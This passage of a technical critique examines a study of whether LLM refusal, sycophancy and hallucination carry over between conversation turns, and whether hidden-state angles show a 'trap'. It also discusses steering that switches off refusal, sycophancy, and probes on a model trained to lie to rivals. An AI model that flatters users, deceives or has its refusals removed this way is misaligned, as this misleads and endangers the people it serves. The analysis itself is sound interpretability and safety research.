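| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 0.74 | 0.38 | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 0.44 | 0.68 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

Each probability in this table is hard to interpret without the other. On Natural Questions, the models got the next question wrong 74% of the time after a hallucination, but also 62% of the time after a correct answer. These questions were hard for the models whatever came before, and the previous reply accounts for a difference of only 12 or 13 points. The 0.74 is therefore weaker evidence than Simhi and colleagues take it to be that hallucinations strongly reinforce later ones. Similarly, the 0.89 for S-neg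 mostly reflects how rare sycophancy was there, since even after a sycophantic reply the next one was free of it 75% of the time.

Simhi and colleagues suggest that refusal persists most because models represent it more distinctly than hallucination, which covers many kinds of failure. Refusal may also persist more because its wording can be reused. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" fits any request, so a model can refuse again by copying it. To hallucinate again, a model has to produce a new mistake, because a wrong answer about a mountain doesn't fit a question about a film.

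To see whether replies further back matter as well, Simhi and colleagues compared histories that differ only in their oldest turn. For two turns, the measure is

$$\Delta_2=P(\text{present}\mid\text{present, present})-P(\text{present}\mid\text{absent, present}),$$

with the older turn written first. For three turns, the behaviour is present in both of the more recent turns and either present or absent in the oldest. The effects of the second and third turns back were positive but much smaller than that of the latest turn. A first-order chain would make them zero, so the true decline is probably somewhat slower than the powers of $\lambda_2$ suggest.

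The closed models followed the pattern of the open ones fairly closely, with the highest traces on S-pos. Traces on S-neg and TriviaQA were close to 1, with Claude Opus 4.5 just below 1 on S-neg. Simhi and colleagues did not test refusal in the closed models because the companies' interfaces filter some requests before the model replies. These experiments therefore provide no evidence about refusal in closed models, although it had the highest traces in the open ones.

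### Questions that cluster

The order of the questions is a reason to doubt that these traces measure carry-over. If a model refuses nearly all requests about some topics and few about others, and requests on the same topic come one after another, its refusals will cluster even if the software clears the conversation before every question.

Suppose that a model refuses 95% of requests on one topic and 30% on another. The topics are equally common, each conversation stays on one of them, and the model has no memory of earlier turns. A refusal is then evidence about the topic. The probability that the conversation is on the first topic, given one refusal, is $0.95/(0.95+0.30)=0.76$. The probability that the next reply is also a refusal is

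$$0.76\times 0.95+0.24\times 0.30\approx 0.79 .$$

After an answer, the conversation is on the second topic with probability $0.70/(0.70+0.05)\approx 0.93$, and the next reply is an answer with probability 0.66. The trace is 1.45, although no reply affected another.

For any mixture of such topics, the trace is

$$1+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\bar r(1-\bar r)},$$

where $r$ is the refusal rate of a topic and $\bar r$ the average rate. With refusal rates of 99% and 26%, the trace would be 1.57, the value for SORRY-Bench.

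Differences of this size between topics are realistic. Xie and colleagues tested 56 models and found that the average model complied with only 9 to 11% of requests about harassment, sexual crimes and crimes involving children, while most models answered nearly all requests for legal advice. The dataset has ten requests in each of 44 categories, so a search for the nearest question will often find one in the same category. It also has 20 rewordings of each request, including versions in slang and technical language. Simhi and colleagues say they removed translation tasks, which suggests that they included the rewordings. If so, some neighbouring questions may have been the same request in different words.

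Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, studied this problem in economics, asking why people who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. Unemployment may itself reduce a person's chances of work, which Heckman calls true state dependence. Or people may differ in lasting ways that make some of them more prone to unemployment throughout, which makes the dependence spurious. He illustrates the difference with urns of red and black balls, where drawing a red ball stands for experiencing an event such as unemployment. In one version, each red draw adds more red balls to the urn, which makes another red draw more likely. In another, each person's urn has a different mixture, which stays the same whatever they draw.

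In a third version, which matters for the two- and three-turn effects, the contents of each urn change gradually and at random, whatever the person draws. Past draws still help to predict future ones, but older draws help less. A list of questions that drifts slowly from topic to topic works the same way. Suppose a model with no memory refuses every request on one topic and 10% on another, and each new question has an 80% chance of staying on the current topic. The trace is then 1.49. The latest turn makes a difference of 49 percentage points to the predicted chance of refusal, the second turn back 14, and the third 2. A drifting topic would therefore produce the steep decline that Simhi and colleagues found, so that decline can't show that the model has any memory or that its memory is short.

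Heckman found both kinds of dependence in his data on married women's employment. For women past the childbearing years, having worked earlier did make later work more likely, but analyses that ignored differences between women greatly exaggerated the effect. The refusal traces could be a similar mixture of both.

### Shuffled and repeated questions

Simhi and colleagues made two comparisons that bear on this. In the first, they shuffled the questions so that neighbouring questions no longer shared a topic. In the second, they compared replies to the same question after different previous states. The last column below shows the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state in the second comparison.

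| Dataset | Similar questions together | Shuffled | Same question, Llama only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| S-pos | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| S-neg | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

Shuffling removed most of the persistence of refusal. Simhi and colleagues conclude that carry-over depends on a coherent conversation. They may be right, since a model may treat an earlier refusal as relevant only when the new request resembles the old one. But shuffling also breaks up the clusters, so clustering would produce the same drop, and the shuffled traces don't distinguish between the two explanations.

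The excess that remains after shuffling is more informative, because topics can no longer cluster. It is 0.12 on S-pos and 0.04 to 0.09 on the refusal datasets, which suggests that the previous reply has a real but small influence. For SORRY-Bench, the reported spread of ±0.11 is larger than the excess. The factual questions show no measurable excess after shuffling.

The comparison on the same question addresses clustering more directly. If Llama refuses a given request more often after a refusal than after an answer, the difficulty of that request cannot be the reason. For SORRY-Bench, the two probabilities are 72.55% and 44.44%, which add up to about 1.17. The previous state thus goes with a difference of 17 percentage points, much less than the 57 in the main results. (The table in the paper seems to have its two row labels the wrong way round compared with the main results, but this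 doesn't affect the sum.)

The sums are not strictly comparable with the main traces, partly because they come from one model instead of three. To get more repeated questions, Simhi and colleagues reduced the pool from up to 5,000 questions to 200, then selected those that had occurred at least once with each state in the last step. These may be questions on which the model has no strong tendency towards one state and history has more influence than usual. It is also unclear how much each question contributes to the percentages. If Simhi and colleagues pooled all replies instead of averaging the differences calculated for each question, some of the clustering would remain in the sums.

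Even a difference within one question could come from the demonstration refusal rather than the previous reply. If all conversations used the same ordered list, a question nearly always followed the same question, and the conversations differed mainly in where they started. Near the start of a conversation, the demonstration was recent and might have made the model more likely to refuse both that question and the one before it. Later, its influence on both might have faded. The two replies would then agree because both depended on carry-over from the demonstration.

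Context does matter for some questions. Among questions that Llama received more than once in the ordered conversations, 10% of those from SORRY-Bench and 16% of those from Do-Not-Answer drew both refusals and answers. For S-pos, 33% had mixed labels. Greedy decoding involves no random choice, so the text before the question must have caused these changes, apart from any due to small numerical differences. But the change can go in either direction, and different wording can also change the label.

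The same count shows that history had a limited effect, since between 84 and 90% of the repeated refusal questions got the same label every time, whatever preceded them. Some of these questions came up only a few times, though, so their labels had little chance to vary. On Do-Not-Answer and TriviaQA, mixed labels were slightly more common after shuffling. If coherence strengthened carry-over, they would be consistently more common in coherent conversations.

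### Randomly assigned replies

A useful baseline would be to give a model such as Llama each question on its own, after only the demonstration. Putting the resulting labels in the original order and calculating their trace would show how much persistence the ordering alone produces. If that trace were 1.5 for SORRY-Bench, carry-over would explain little of the persistence, and if it were 1.1, clustering could not be the main explanation.

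Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, uses a similar comparison for sycophancy. Each multiple-choice question appears once in a clean context and once after a user has repeatedly insisted on a particular wrong answer and then asked the model to disregard this. The measure is

$$\Delta=p_{\text{after}}(w)-p_{\text{clean}}(w),$$

where $w$ is the wrong answer in question. Subtracting the clean probability removes the difficulty of the item, since a tempting wrong answer is tempting in both contexts. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions from many fields, Mistral-7B gave the wrong answer 66 percentage points more probability after the pressure and the request to ignore it, and Qwen2.5-14B gave it 27 points more. On TruthfulQA, which is about common misconceptions, the larger Qwen models showed only small differences.

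This is much stronger evidence than a trace that history has an effect, but the effect is different from the one Simhi and colleagues study. They ask whether giving in on one question makes a model more likely to give in on the next. Here, the user argued for one answer to a question, and the model then faced the same question again.

A comparison with a clean context also can't show whether an effect comes from the content of earlier turns or just from their presence. According to *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), previous conversations with a user were associated with a 25% increase in agreement for Llama 4 Scout, and in some models synthetic conversations had about the same effect as real ones. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. A test of whether sycophancy persists therefore needs two histories of similar length, one with a sycophantic earlier reply and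 one without.

The cleanest design would assign that reply at random. An experimenter would choose an earlier request that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, and sample replies of both kinds. Each conversation would then include one of these replies, chosen at random, followed by the same new request. The user's messages would be identical in both groups, so neither topic nor difficulty could explain a difference. Using the model's own replies would avoid inserting text that it would hardly ever produce.

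The refusal rate after a refusal minus the refusal rate after an answer would correspond to $\lambda_2$, without the clustering. Varying the similarity of the two requests would test whether coherence matters. Placing the assigned reply two, three or five turns back would measure how the effect fades instead of deriving it from a formula.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) comes close to this design. It gave nine commercial models the same request with no earlier turn, after a question they had answered, or after an unrelated request they had refused. Compared with no earlier turn, the unrelated refusal significantly lowered compliance in five models and raised it in two. The answered question and the refused request differed in wording and topic, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the model's reply. But because refusal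 lowered compliance in some models and raised it in others, an average trace for refusal may not describe every model.

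## The angle between hidden states and the claim of a geometric trap

Simhi and colleagues also looked for a counterpart of this persistence inside the three open models. For each behaviour, they measured the angle between the average hidden state of replies that show it and the average of replies that don't. They found larger angles for the behaviours that persisted more, and conclude that history can trap a model geometrically. On the paper's project page, they write that "gaps in latent space confine the model's trajectory". The angles give some information about how models represent these behaviours, but they are weak evidence that the trajectory is confined.

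### From hidden states to an angle

For every reply, Simhi and colleagues recorded one hidden state, at the first token of the answer and 85% of the way through the layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, that is around layer 27. They then took these steps for each model and dataset:

1. They split the states at random into two halves.
2. In one half, they averaged the states of replies with the behaviour ($h_+$) and of replies without it ($h_-$). The angle between the two averages is the reference angle.
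3. They built two perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the plane containing both averages.
4. They projected every state from the other half onto this plane, which reduces thousands of numbers to two.
5. They looked for the rotation that best carries the projected states of one turn onto those of the next, separately for replies that kept the behaviour, lost it, gained it or stayed without it.

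Step 3 uses the Gram-Schmidt procedure. The first vector points along $h_-$, and the second along whatever remains of $h_+$ after subtracting its component in that direction:

$$B_1=\frac{h_-}{\|h_-\|},\qquad B_2=\frac{h_+-(h_+\cdot B_1)\,B_1}{\|h_+-(h_+\cdot B_1)\,B_1\|}.$$

Suppose hidden states had only three numbers, with $h_-=(10,0,0)$ and $h_+=(8,6,0)$. Then $B_1=(1,0,0)$. Removing the part of $h_+$ along $B_1$ leaves $(0,6,0)$, so $B_2=(0,1,0)$. In the plane, the averages are at $(10,0)$ and $(8,6)$, and the reference angle is $\arctan(6/8)\approx 36.9$ degrees.

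Suppose the model answers one request with a state of $(10,0,0)$ and refuses the next with a state of $(9,3,5)$. The projection drops the third coordinate and leaves $(9,3)$, which is at an angle of $\arctan(3/9)\approx 18.4$ degrees from the first state. This is half the reference angle. Simhi and colleagues call this an incomplete rotation and interpret it as a trace of the earlier behaviour.

In step 5, they fit a single rotation to all switches of the same kind. If $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the projected states before and after switch $k$, the best-fitting angle is

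$$\theta=\operatorname{atan2}\Big(\sum_k (x_{k1}y_{k2}-x_{k2}y_{k1}),\ \sum_k x_k\cdot y_k\Big),$$

where atan2 gives the angle whose tangent is the first sum divided by the second, in the correct quadrant. Add a second switch to the example, from $(10,0)$ all the way to $(8,6)$. The sums are 90 and 170, and the fitted angle is 27.9 degrees, or 76% of the reference angle. One switch was complete and the other stopped halfway, so a fitted value of 76% doesn't mean that a typical switch stops three quarters of the way.

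The reference angle also depends on any component that all the states share. If every state in the example had an extra 20 in its first coordinate, the averages would be just as far apart, but the angle between them would be 12.1 degrees. A difference in angle between two models may therefore reflect such shared components. The angle is also calculated only from the averages, so it doesn't reflect how spread out each group is. Two groups with averages 10 degrees apart might overlap almost completely or not at all.

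### Reference angles and incomplete switches

The table gives the reference angles in degrees. The last two columns show how far the states turned when the behaviour changed, as a percentage of the reference angle, averaged over the three models and both directions of change.

| Behaviour and dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | Switch, similar questions together | Switch, shuffled |
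|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 66.5 | 46.4 | 42.7 | 94 | 101 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 54.3 | 38.6 | 34.0 | 78 | 99 |
| Sycophancy, S-pos | 14.6 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 73 | 85 |
| Sycophancy, S-neg | 28.2 | 22.6 | 23.6 | 99 | 89 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 11.3 | 11.7 | 9.6 | 67 | 79 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 13.1 | 6.4 | 13.9 | 50 | 83 |

Refusal has by far the largest angles, at 34 to 67 degrees, and hallucination has the smallest, at 6 to 14 degrees. In conversations that grouped similar questions together, the average switch covered 77% of the reference angle. When the behaviour stayed the same, the states hardly turned.

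Incomplete rotation does not appear to be a sign of being trapped, because it was not most pronounced where behaviour persisted most. Refusal on SORRY-Bench was among the most persistent behaviours, yet its switches were nearly complete. On TriviaQA, where the previous reply made the least difference, the states turned only halfway. Across the six datasets, switches tended to be more complete where the trace was higher, although six datasets are too few to establish a trend.

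Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that these results are mixed. They suggest that S-neg is a special case, because only 13% of replies there were sycophantic and the states may drift back towards the usual behaviour. They note that this can't explain SORRY-Bench, where 73% of replies were refusals.

### Eighteen points in three groups

The main evidence for the trap is a Spearman correlation of 0.78 between the trace and the reference angle across all 18 combinations of model and dataset. Simhi and colleagues report a p-value below 0.0002. Spearman's measure compares ranks, so a value of 1 would mean that both quantities put the combinations in the same order.

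That p-value is appropriate for 18 independent cases, but these fall into groups by behaviour. Refusal is high on both measures, hallucination is low on both, and sycophancy is mostly in between. Suppose that the three groups of six didn't overlap on either measure, and that within each group the trace and the angle were unrelated. The groups would have average ranks of 3.5, 9.5 and 15.5. The variance of these averages is 24, and the variance of all 18 ranks is 26.9, so the expected correlation would be

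$$\frac{24}{26.9}\approx 0.89 .$$

A correlation of 0.78 can therefore arise without any relation between angle and persistence within a behaviour. The averages per dataset don't suggest such a relation either. S-neg has a larger average angle than S-pos (24.8 degrees compared with 21.6) but a much lower trace. SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer also rank in opposite orders on angle and trace, as do TriviaQA and Natural Questions, though the differences in trace there are tiny.

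The remaining evidence is a match between two rankings of three behaviours. Three items can be ranked in six ways, so two unrelated rankings would agree one time in six.

The correlation was above 0.77 within each model, and it was 0.78 in conversations of 10 turns and 0.82 in conversations of 15. These checks all use the same six datasets, so they show that the pattern is stable for these behaviours, but not that it would hold for others. Simhi and colleagues also compared states at 30%, 50%, 85% and 100% of the models' depth. The correlation was above 0.60 at all four depths and highest at 85%, which they used for their main results. A stronger test would include several dozen behaviours, or variations of one behaviour that change the angle but not the questions.

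### Large angles without persistence

Shuffling the questions lowered the average trace from 1.31 to 1.06 but barely changed the average reference angle, which went from 27.1 to 27.0 degrees. Llama's angle on SORRY-Bench rose slightly, from 66.5 to 69.0 degrees. If a wide angle were enough to trap a model in its earlier behavior, refusals would have persisted in the shuffled conversations too.

Simhi and colleagues agree that the separation remains after shuffling while the carry-over does not, and they conclude that a trap also requires a coherent conversation. They also ran two tests that mixed topics within a conversation. The correlation disappeared when two topics alternated, but was 0.79 when the previous turn was on the same topic and the turn before that was on a different one. They take this as a sign that the latest turn matters most. But these arrangements also determine whether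 neighbouring questions are similar, so the clustering of questions predicts the same results.

A large angle for refusal doesn't depend on having a conversation. Simhi and colleagues cite *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Andy Arditi and colleagues, to explain why refusal is so distinct. Arditi and colleagues gave models separate harmful and harmless requests and took the difference between the average hidden states of the two sets. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing the resulting direction from the residual stream stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

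Later studies found more than one direction related to refusal. According to a review in *Minionese*, a 2026 study of safety in several languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusals for different reasons have geometrically different directions, though steering along any of them has much the same effect. The average refusal in the study by Simhi and colleagues may therefore combine several kinds, but this does not make refusal less distinct from answering.

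The architecture gives another reason to doubt the idea of confinement. The model computes the hidden state at the start of the seventh reply afresh from a new token, rather than by moving the state from the sixth reply. The "trajectory" is a line that researchers draw between separate positions, and a switch of 60 degrees need not be any harder for the network than one of 10.

Depth also matters, because a state recorded after layer 27 of 32 can affect later tokens only through attention in the last five layers. Any effect of a previous refusal on the first 27 layers comes from states in earlier layers, which the main analysis doesn't cover.

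Lampinen and colleagues found that adding one exchange to the end of a conversation partly reversed the shift it had caused in a model's representation of factual questions. In that exchange, the user said that the model had been undergoing evaluation and asked it to review its earlier replies, and the model's scripted response criticized them.

### The reply about to begin

The angle may simply measure which kind of reply the model is about to give. *REVEAL* (2026), a study of hidden states in AI agents, distinguishes the state at the last token of the marker that opens a reply, which comes before any of the reply's words, from the state at the first word, which already includes that word. Simhi and colleagues describe their position as the first answer token, which suggests that the states they measured already include the first word of the reply.

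If so, the first word of each reply could produce much of the pattern in the angles. Refusals often begin with "I", as in "I'm sorry" or "I can't". Replies that agree or disagree with a user have a handful of common openings. Right and wrong answers to a trivia question can both begin with almost any name. These differences would give refusal a large angle, hallucination a small one and sycophancy something in between, even if earlier turns had no influence.

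Measuring the hidden state one token earlier would exclude the reply's first word, but the state would still contain information about the reply. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on hidden states from the prompt that could predict properties of the whole response, including its length, the model's confidence and whether the answer would be factually consistent. *LARFT* (2026) finds that the state at the first generated token predicts the reply's length. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), hidden states predicted the next few tokens better as more of the model's own output accumulated in the context. The task there was generating random samples, but the same tendency in a long chat would make the state at the start of a reply even more informative about what follows.

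*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that, in a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning largely determined whether the model would refuse. The model consistently refused when its reasoning began with someone asking it how to commit identity theft, and consistently complied when its reasoning began with an attempt to work out how someone might do so. Two of the three models studied by Simhi and colleagues also reason before they answer. If the first answer token comes after the reasoning, these models have already written out their decision by then.

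Hidden states in late layers may be especially closely tied to the model's final decision about how to respond. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards a compliant persona, which cut its refusal rate from 97% to 2%. Adding the refusal direction back in late layers restored some refusals, but adding it in early layers did not. They conclude that late layers control whether a refusal is expressed, after earlier layers have computed it. A large angle at 85% depth may therefore reflect a difference in what the model is about to write more than a difference in how earlier turns affected it.

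This reading also explains a result that Simhi and colleagues cite for their own reading. The size of the rotation distinguished turns where the behaviour changed from turns where it stayed the same, with an area under the curve of 0.74 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. States that encode the coming reply would produce this difference in any sequence of replies. However, if the states encoded only the type of reply, they should rotate by the full reference angle, on average, at every switch. They rotated by less than that, which needs another explanation.

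### Borderline questions

The questions themselves are one possible explanation. A model is most likely to switch between refusing and answering when a request is borderline, and the hidden states for such requests may lie between the two averages regardless of the earlier turns.

Suppose that a dataset contains three equally common kinds of request, and that earlier turns have no effect at all:

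| Kind of request | Share refused | Angle when refused | Angle when answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | 100% | 40° | – |
| Borderline | 50% | 25° | 15° |
| Harmless | 0% | – | 0° |

Two thirds of the refusals are at 40 degrees and one third at 25, so their average is 35. The average for answers is 5, which makes the reference angle about 30 degrees. If each conversation contains only one kind of request, switches occur only among the borderline requests and cover 10 degrees, a third of the reference angle. If the requests are shuffled, a switch goes between an average answer and an average refusal and covers the full 30 degrees. The order of the requests therefore determines whether the rotation is incomplete, even though this model has no memory.

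The refusal datasets show this pattern. Switches covered 94% and 78% of the reference angle when similar questions were grouped together, and about 100% after shuffling. Simhi and colleagues interpret the increase as a loss of carry-over, but a model without carry-over would show the same increase.

Some independent evidence supports the idea that borderline requests have intermediate states. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) finds that harmful and benign prompts form two clusters, and that models are most likely to mistakenly refuse benign prompts near the border between them. However, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds that the direction from answered requests to mistakenly refused ones differs from the direction for harmful requests and varies between layers, so mistaken refusals are not simply halfway along the same line. But projecting a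 state onto a plane keeps only the part that lies in the plane, so a refusal in a somewhat different direction could still look like an incomplete rotation.

Borderline questions can't explain the whole shortfall. After shuffling, switches on the sycophancy and factual datasets still covered only 79 to 89% of the reference angle. Some of the remaining shortfall may be real carry-over, especially on S-pos, which had the highest trace after shuffling. Some may be statistical, because Simhi and colleagues appear to take the reference angle from the same half of the data that defined the plane. Chance variation pushes the averages in that half slightly further apart, so states from the other half would tend to fall short of the reference angle even if history had no influence. This effect matters most for small angles, such as those for factual questions.

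To address concerns about the questions, Simhi and colleagues compare Llama's answers to the same question after different previous states. But this comparison covers only the model's replies, and they report no angles for it. A test of whether incomplete rotation comes from history would hold the question and the type of reply fixed, and compare the hidden states after an earlier refusal with those after an earlier answer. The recorded conversations may already contain enough repeated questions for this.

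### What a test for basins involves

Nobody appears to have repeated these angle measurements or disputed them directly, but later work tests a more precise version of the idea. In physics, a marble in a bowl, or basin, is trapped because it rolls back after a small push. Showing that hidden states are trapped in the same way requires pushing them and checking whether they return, and measuring the angle between two averages doesn't do that.

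Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, examined how a network's layers respond to changes in a hidden state. They drew a circle through the state, centred on the origin so that every point had the same length, and ran each point through several layers. In some regions, which they call basins, the layers reduced small differences, so neighbouring points came out relatively close together. In the barriers between basins, the layers spread neighbouring points apart.

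In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found two such basins along the refusal direction, one containing states from refusals and the other containing states from normal answers. They then asked the model why the sky is blue and moved the state at the first token of its response into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the states at the following tokens tended to lie in that basin too.

This is much closer to what the word "trap" implies, because Finlayson and colleagues changed a state and observed the consequences. But their basins act from layer to layer at a single token position, and they didn't test whether a refusal in one turn affects the next. Even within the reply, later tokens could attend to the altered state and to the opening words of the refusal, which could explain why the refusal continued without the basin. The refusal experiment was also an illustration that used only a few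 requests.

In their larger test, they adjusted the steering strength for each of 10,000 tokens of English web text so that the state landed at the bottom of the basin for Chinese. The model then chose a non-Chinese token 6.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength from earlier tuning. The basins therefore provide some useful information about how the network will respond.

Other studies use similar terms for different things. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) reports that pushing the states of factual answers towards a hallucination basin made hallucination more likely, but its basins also describe changes across layers. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), models talked to copies of themselves, and their late replies settled into regions characteristic of each model. This result doesn't show that one refusal or mistake makes another more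 likely.

### Changing the angle but not the text

Simhi and colleagues say in their limitations that their work "does not strictly demonstrate causality". They also mention that their conversations are synthetic, the results on switches are mixed, and the geometric analysis covers only one step of history. They see the correlation as groundwork for later interventions.

Such an intervention could build on the design with randomly assigned replies described earlier, using pairs of conversations that differ only in whether one earlier reply is a refusal or an answer. The researchers would also record the model's state for the final request alone. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) recommends measuring the effect of history by comparing the full conversation, the user's messages alone and the final message alone. If the final request alone already produced an intermediate state, history would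 not be needed to explain it.

The averages that define the plane should also come from isolated requests. Simhi and colleagues averaged over all turns, so any carry-over would already be part of their reference angle. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses documents with a hidden property that changes partway through, and avoids a similar problem by averaging only over the text before the first change.

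The decisive step would be to alter the stored states of the earlier refusal while leaving its words unchanged. The researchers could use activation patching, which *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* calls an interchange intervention. They would replace only the part of each state that lies in the plane, using values from the paired conversation in which the model answered. They would have to do this at several depths, for the reason given above, and then let the model respond to the new request.

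Suppose the model refuses the new request 60% of the time after a refusal and 40% of the time after an answer. If the replacement lowers the 60% to 45%, that part of the state accounts for about three quarters of the effect of history. If an equally large change in a random direction does the same, the plane has no special role. Rotating the states by a quarter, a half and three quarters of the reference angle would help show whether there is a barrier. If there is, small rotations should have little effect, and a slightly larger one should suddenly have a much larger effect.

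Changing the hidden state at the start of the new reply would not show whether earlier turns influenced the reply. Late in the network, that state almost determines the first word, so changing it would affect the reply even if earlier turns had no influence. Arditi et al. and Finlayson et al. have already shown that steering can cause refusals.

Another useful test would separate the wording of a refusal from whether the refusal still applies. *Lost with a Map* (2026) uses pairs of dialogues about restaurants and hotels in which the user's first preference appears in the same words and at the same positions. Only the last message differs, and it determines whether that preference still applies. A similar pair could contain the same refusal, with a last message that withdraws the refused request in one dialogue and leaves it in place in the other. If the model simply copies the refusal's words,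 the refusal should have much the same effect in both.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing experiment in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They replaced Qwen3-14B's earlier replies with neutral text, then restored the original hidden state at the end of the last user message. On a table-to-text task, restoring the state gave some sign of undoing the benefit of the replacement, but the uncertainty in a second sample was too large to confirm this. They conclude that they have not shown that the hidden state transmits the effect. They did not study refusal or measure reference angles, so the trap claim still lacks a direct test.

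## Probes for truth that reverse during a conversation

Simhi and colleagues used one plane per dataset to compare hidden states from all turns. This comparison assumes that a direction in hidden-state space means the same thing early and late in a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues tested that assumption for factuality. They found that a direction could separate true from false answers at the start of a conversation, but later give false answers higher scores than true ones.

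### Both answers to every question

Most of their experiments use Gemma 3 27B, the largest Gemma 3 model, and two kinds of yes/no questions. Generic questions are about basic science or the model itself, such as "Are you a large language model?" Topic questions are about the subject of a specific conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are subjective conscious experiences.) A language model wrote the questions and then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer became correct. The researchers removed ambiguous questions by hand and made sure "Yes" was the correct answer to half of the questions in each set.

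The probe is the logistic regression described earlier, which scores both possible answers to each question. The states for "Yes" and "No" differ simply because the words differ. Because the data are balanced, the word alone gives no clue to whether the answer is right, and the regression has to use something in the state that depends on how the answer fits the question. Measuring after the answer also gives a score for answers the model would not have chosen.

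To summarize the scores, Lampinen and colleagues compute a margin. Let $\phi(q,a)$ be the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$ before conversion to a probability, and let $a^+$ and $a^-$ be the factual and non-factual answers. Then

$$\text{margin}=\sum_{i}\Big[\phi(q_i,a_i^+)-\phi(q_i,a_i^-)\Big].$$

Here is the calculation for two questions, with invented scores:

| Question | Factual answer | Early: Yes / No | Early difference | Late: Yes / No | Late difference |
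|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can doctors measure the energy of chakras? | No | −2 / 3 | 5 | 2 / −1 | −3 |
| Is chakra healing medically unproven? | Yes | 2 / −1 | 3 | −1 / 0 | −1 |

The margin falls from 8 early in the conversation to −4 later, so the probe now ranks the wrong answers higher. Adding the same amount to all four scores leaves the margin unchanged. Adding 2 to both "Yes" scores also leaves it unchanged, because the difference falls by 2 for one question and rises by 2 for the other. A general drift towards "Yes" therefore can't make the margin negative on a balanced set. Because the margin is a sum, its size grows with the number of questions, so its sign is easier to compare between sets.

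### Opposite day

In a warm-up experiment, Lampinen and colleagues fitted the probe on questions with no earlier conversation, then applied it during a three-turn dialogue. The user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The scripted assistant plays along by saying that today is not opposite day, then answers two questions wrongly, claiming in one answer that the Earth is a million times larger than the sun.

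After the announcement, the probe separated factual from non-factual answers to new questions much less clearly. After the two examples, it ranked non-factual answers above factual ones. A direction fitted on questions about ethics also reversed.

The direction probably tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is a simpler explanation than the model coming to believe in a giant Earth. The training examples had no earlier conversation, so the expected answer was always the factual one, and the direction could have tracked either one.

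Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how large this problem can be. In his game, a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies gets identical labels for "the true bit" and "the prescribed answer". In conversations with rivals the two are opposites, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}+\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}}=1 .$$

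AUROC, the area under the curve used earlier, is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For a Gemma-2-9B model trained to lie to rivals, the probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on truth at the final layer. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals reached 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the near-zero score did not mean that the model had lost the information. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may be recovering a copy of the input, because the prompt states the bit.

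Lampinen and colleagues applied a similar remedy in their later experiments. They added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data and labelled each answer by whether it was actually true, so a direction that tracks the expected answer misclassifies these examples.

This rules out one alternative to truth, but the direction could still track what the speaker believes. Someone playing the opposite-day game knows that the Earth is smaller than the sun, so such a direction would give the right labels in both kinds of training data. It would still reverse in a conversation that casts the model as a sincere believer in something false.

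### Two replayed conversations

The main experiments replay two conversations that Gemma did not write. One is part of a published dialogue about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, a model describes the power of chakras, the energy centres of some Indian spiritual traditions, and eventually calls itself a god. Lampinen and colleagues chose this dramatic example partly because its questions have answers that are harder to dispute than those to questions about consciousness.

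In both conversations, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for topic questions became negative. The model's own answers changed too. These are the percentages it got right:

| Questions | No earlier turns | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
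| The model itself | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

A model that answered "Yes" to everything would get half of a balanced set right, so the 0% on chakras means that the model gave the wrong answer whether that was "Yes" or "No". The result on consciousness is less decisive. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 22 questions, on which random guessing would score 36.4% or lower about one time in seven. Accuracy clearly fell from 86.4%, but the model may have been answering roughly at random rather than consistently giving the opposite answers.

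The chakra conversation also affected questions about the model itself, even though these count as generic. This is unsurprising, because the model calls itself a god in that conversation. The conversation had the least effect on questions about unrelated knowledge.

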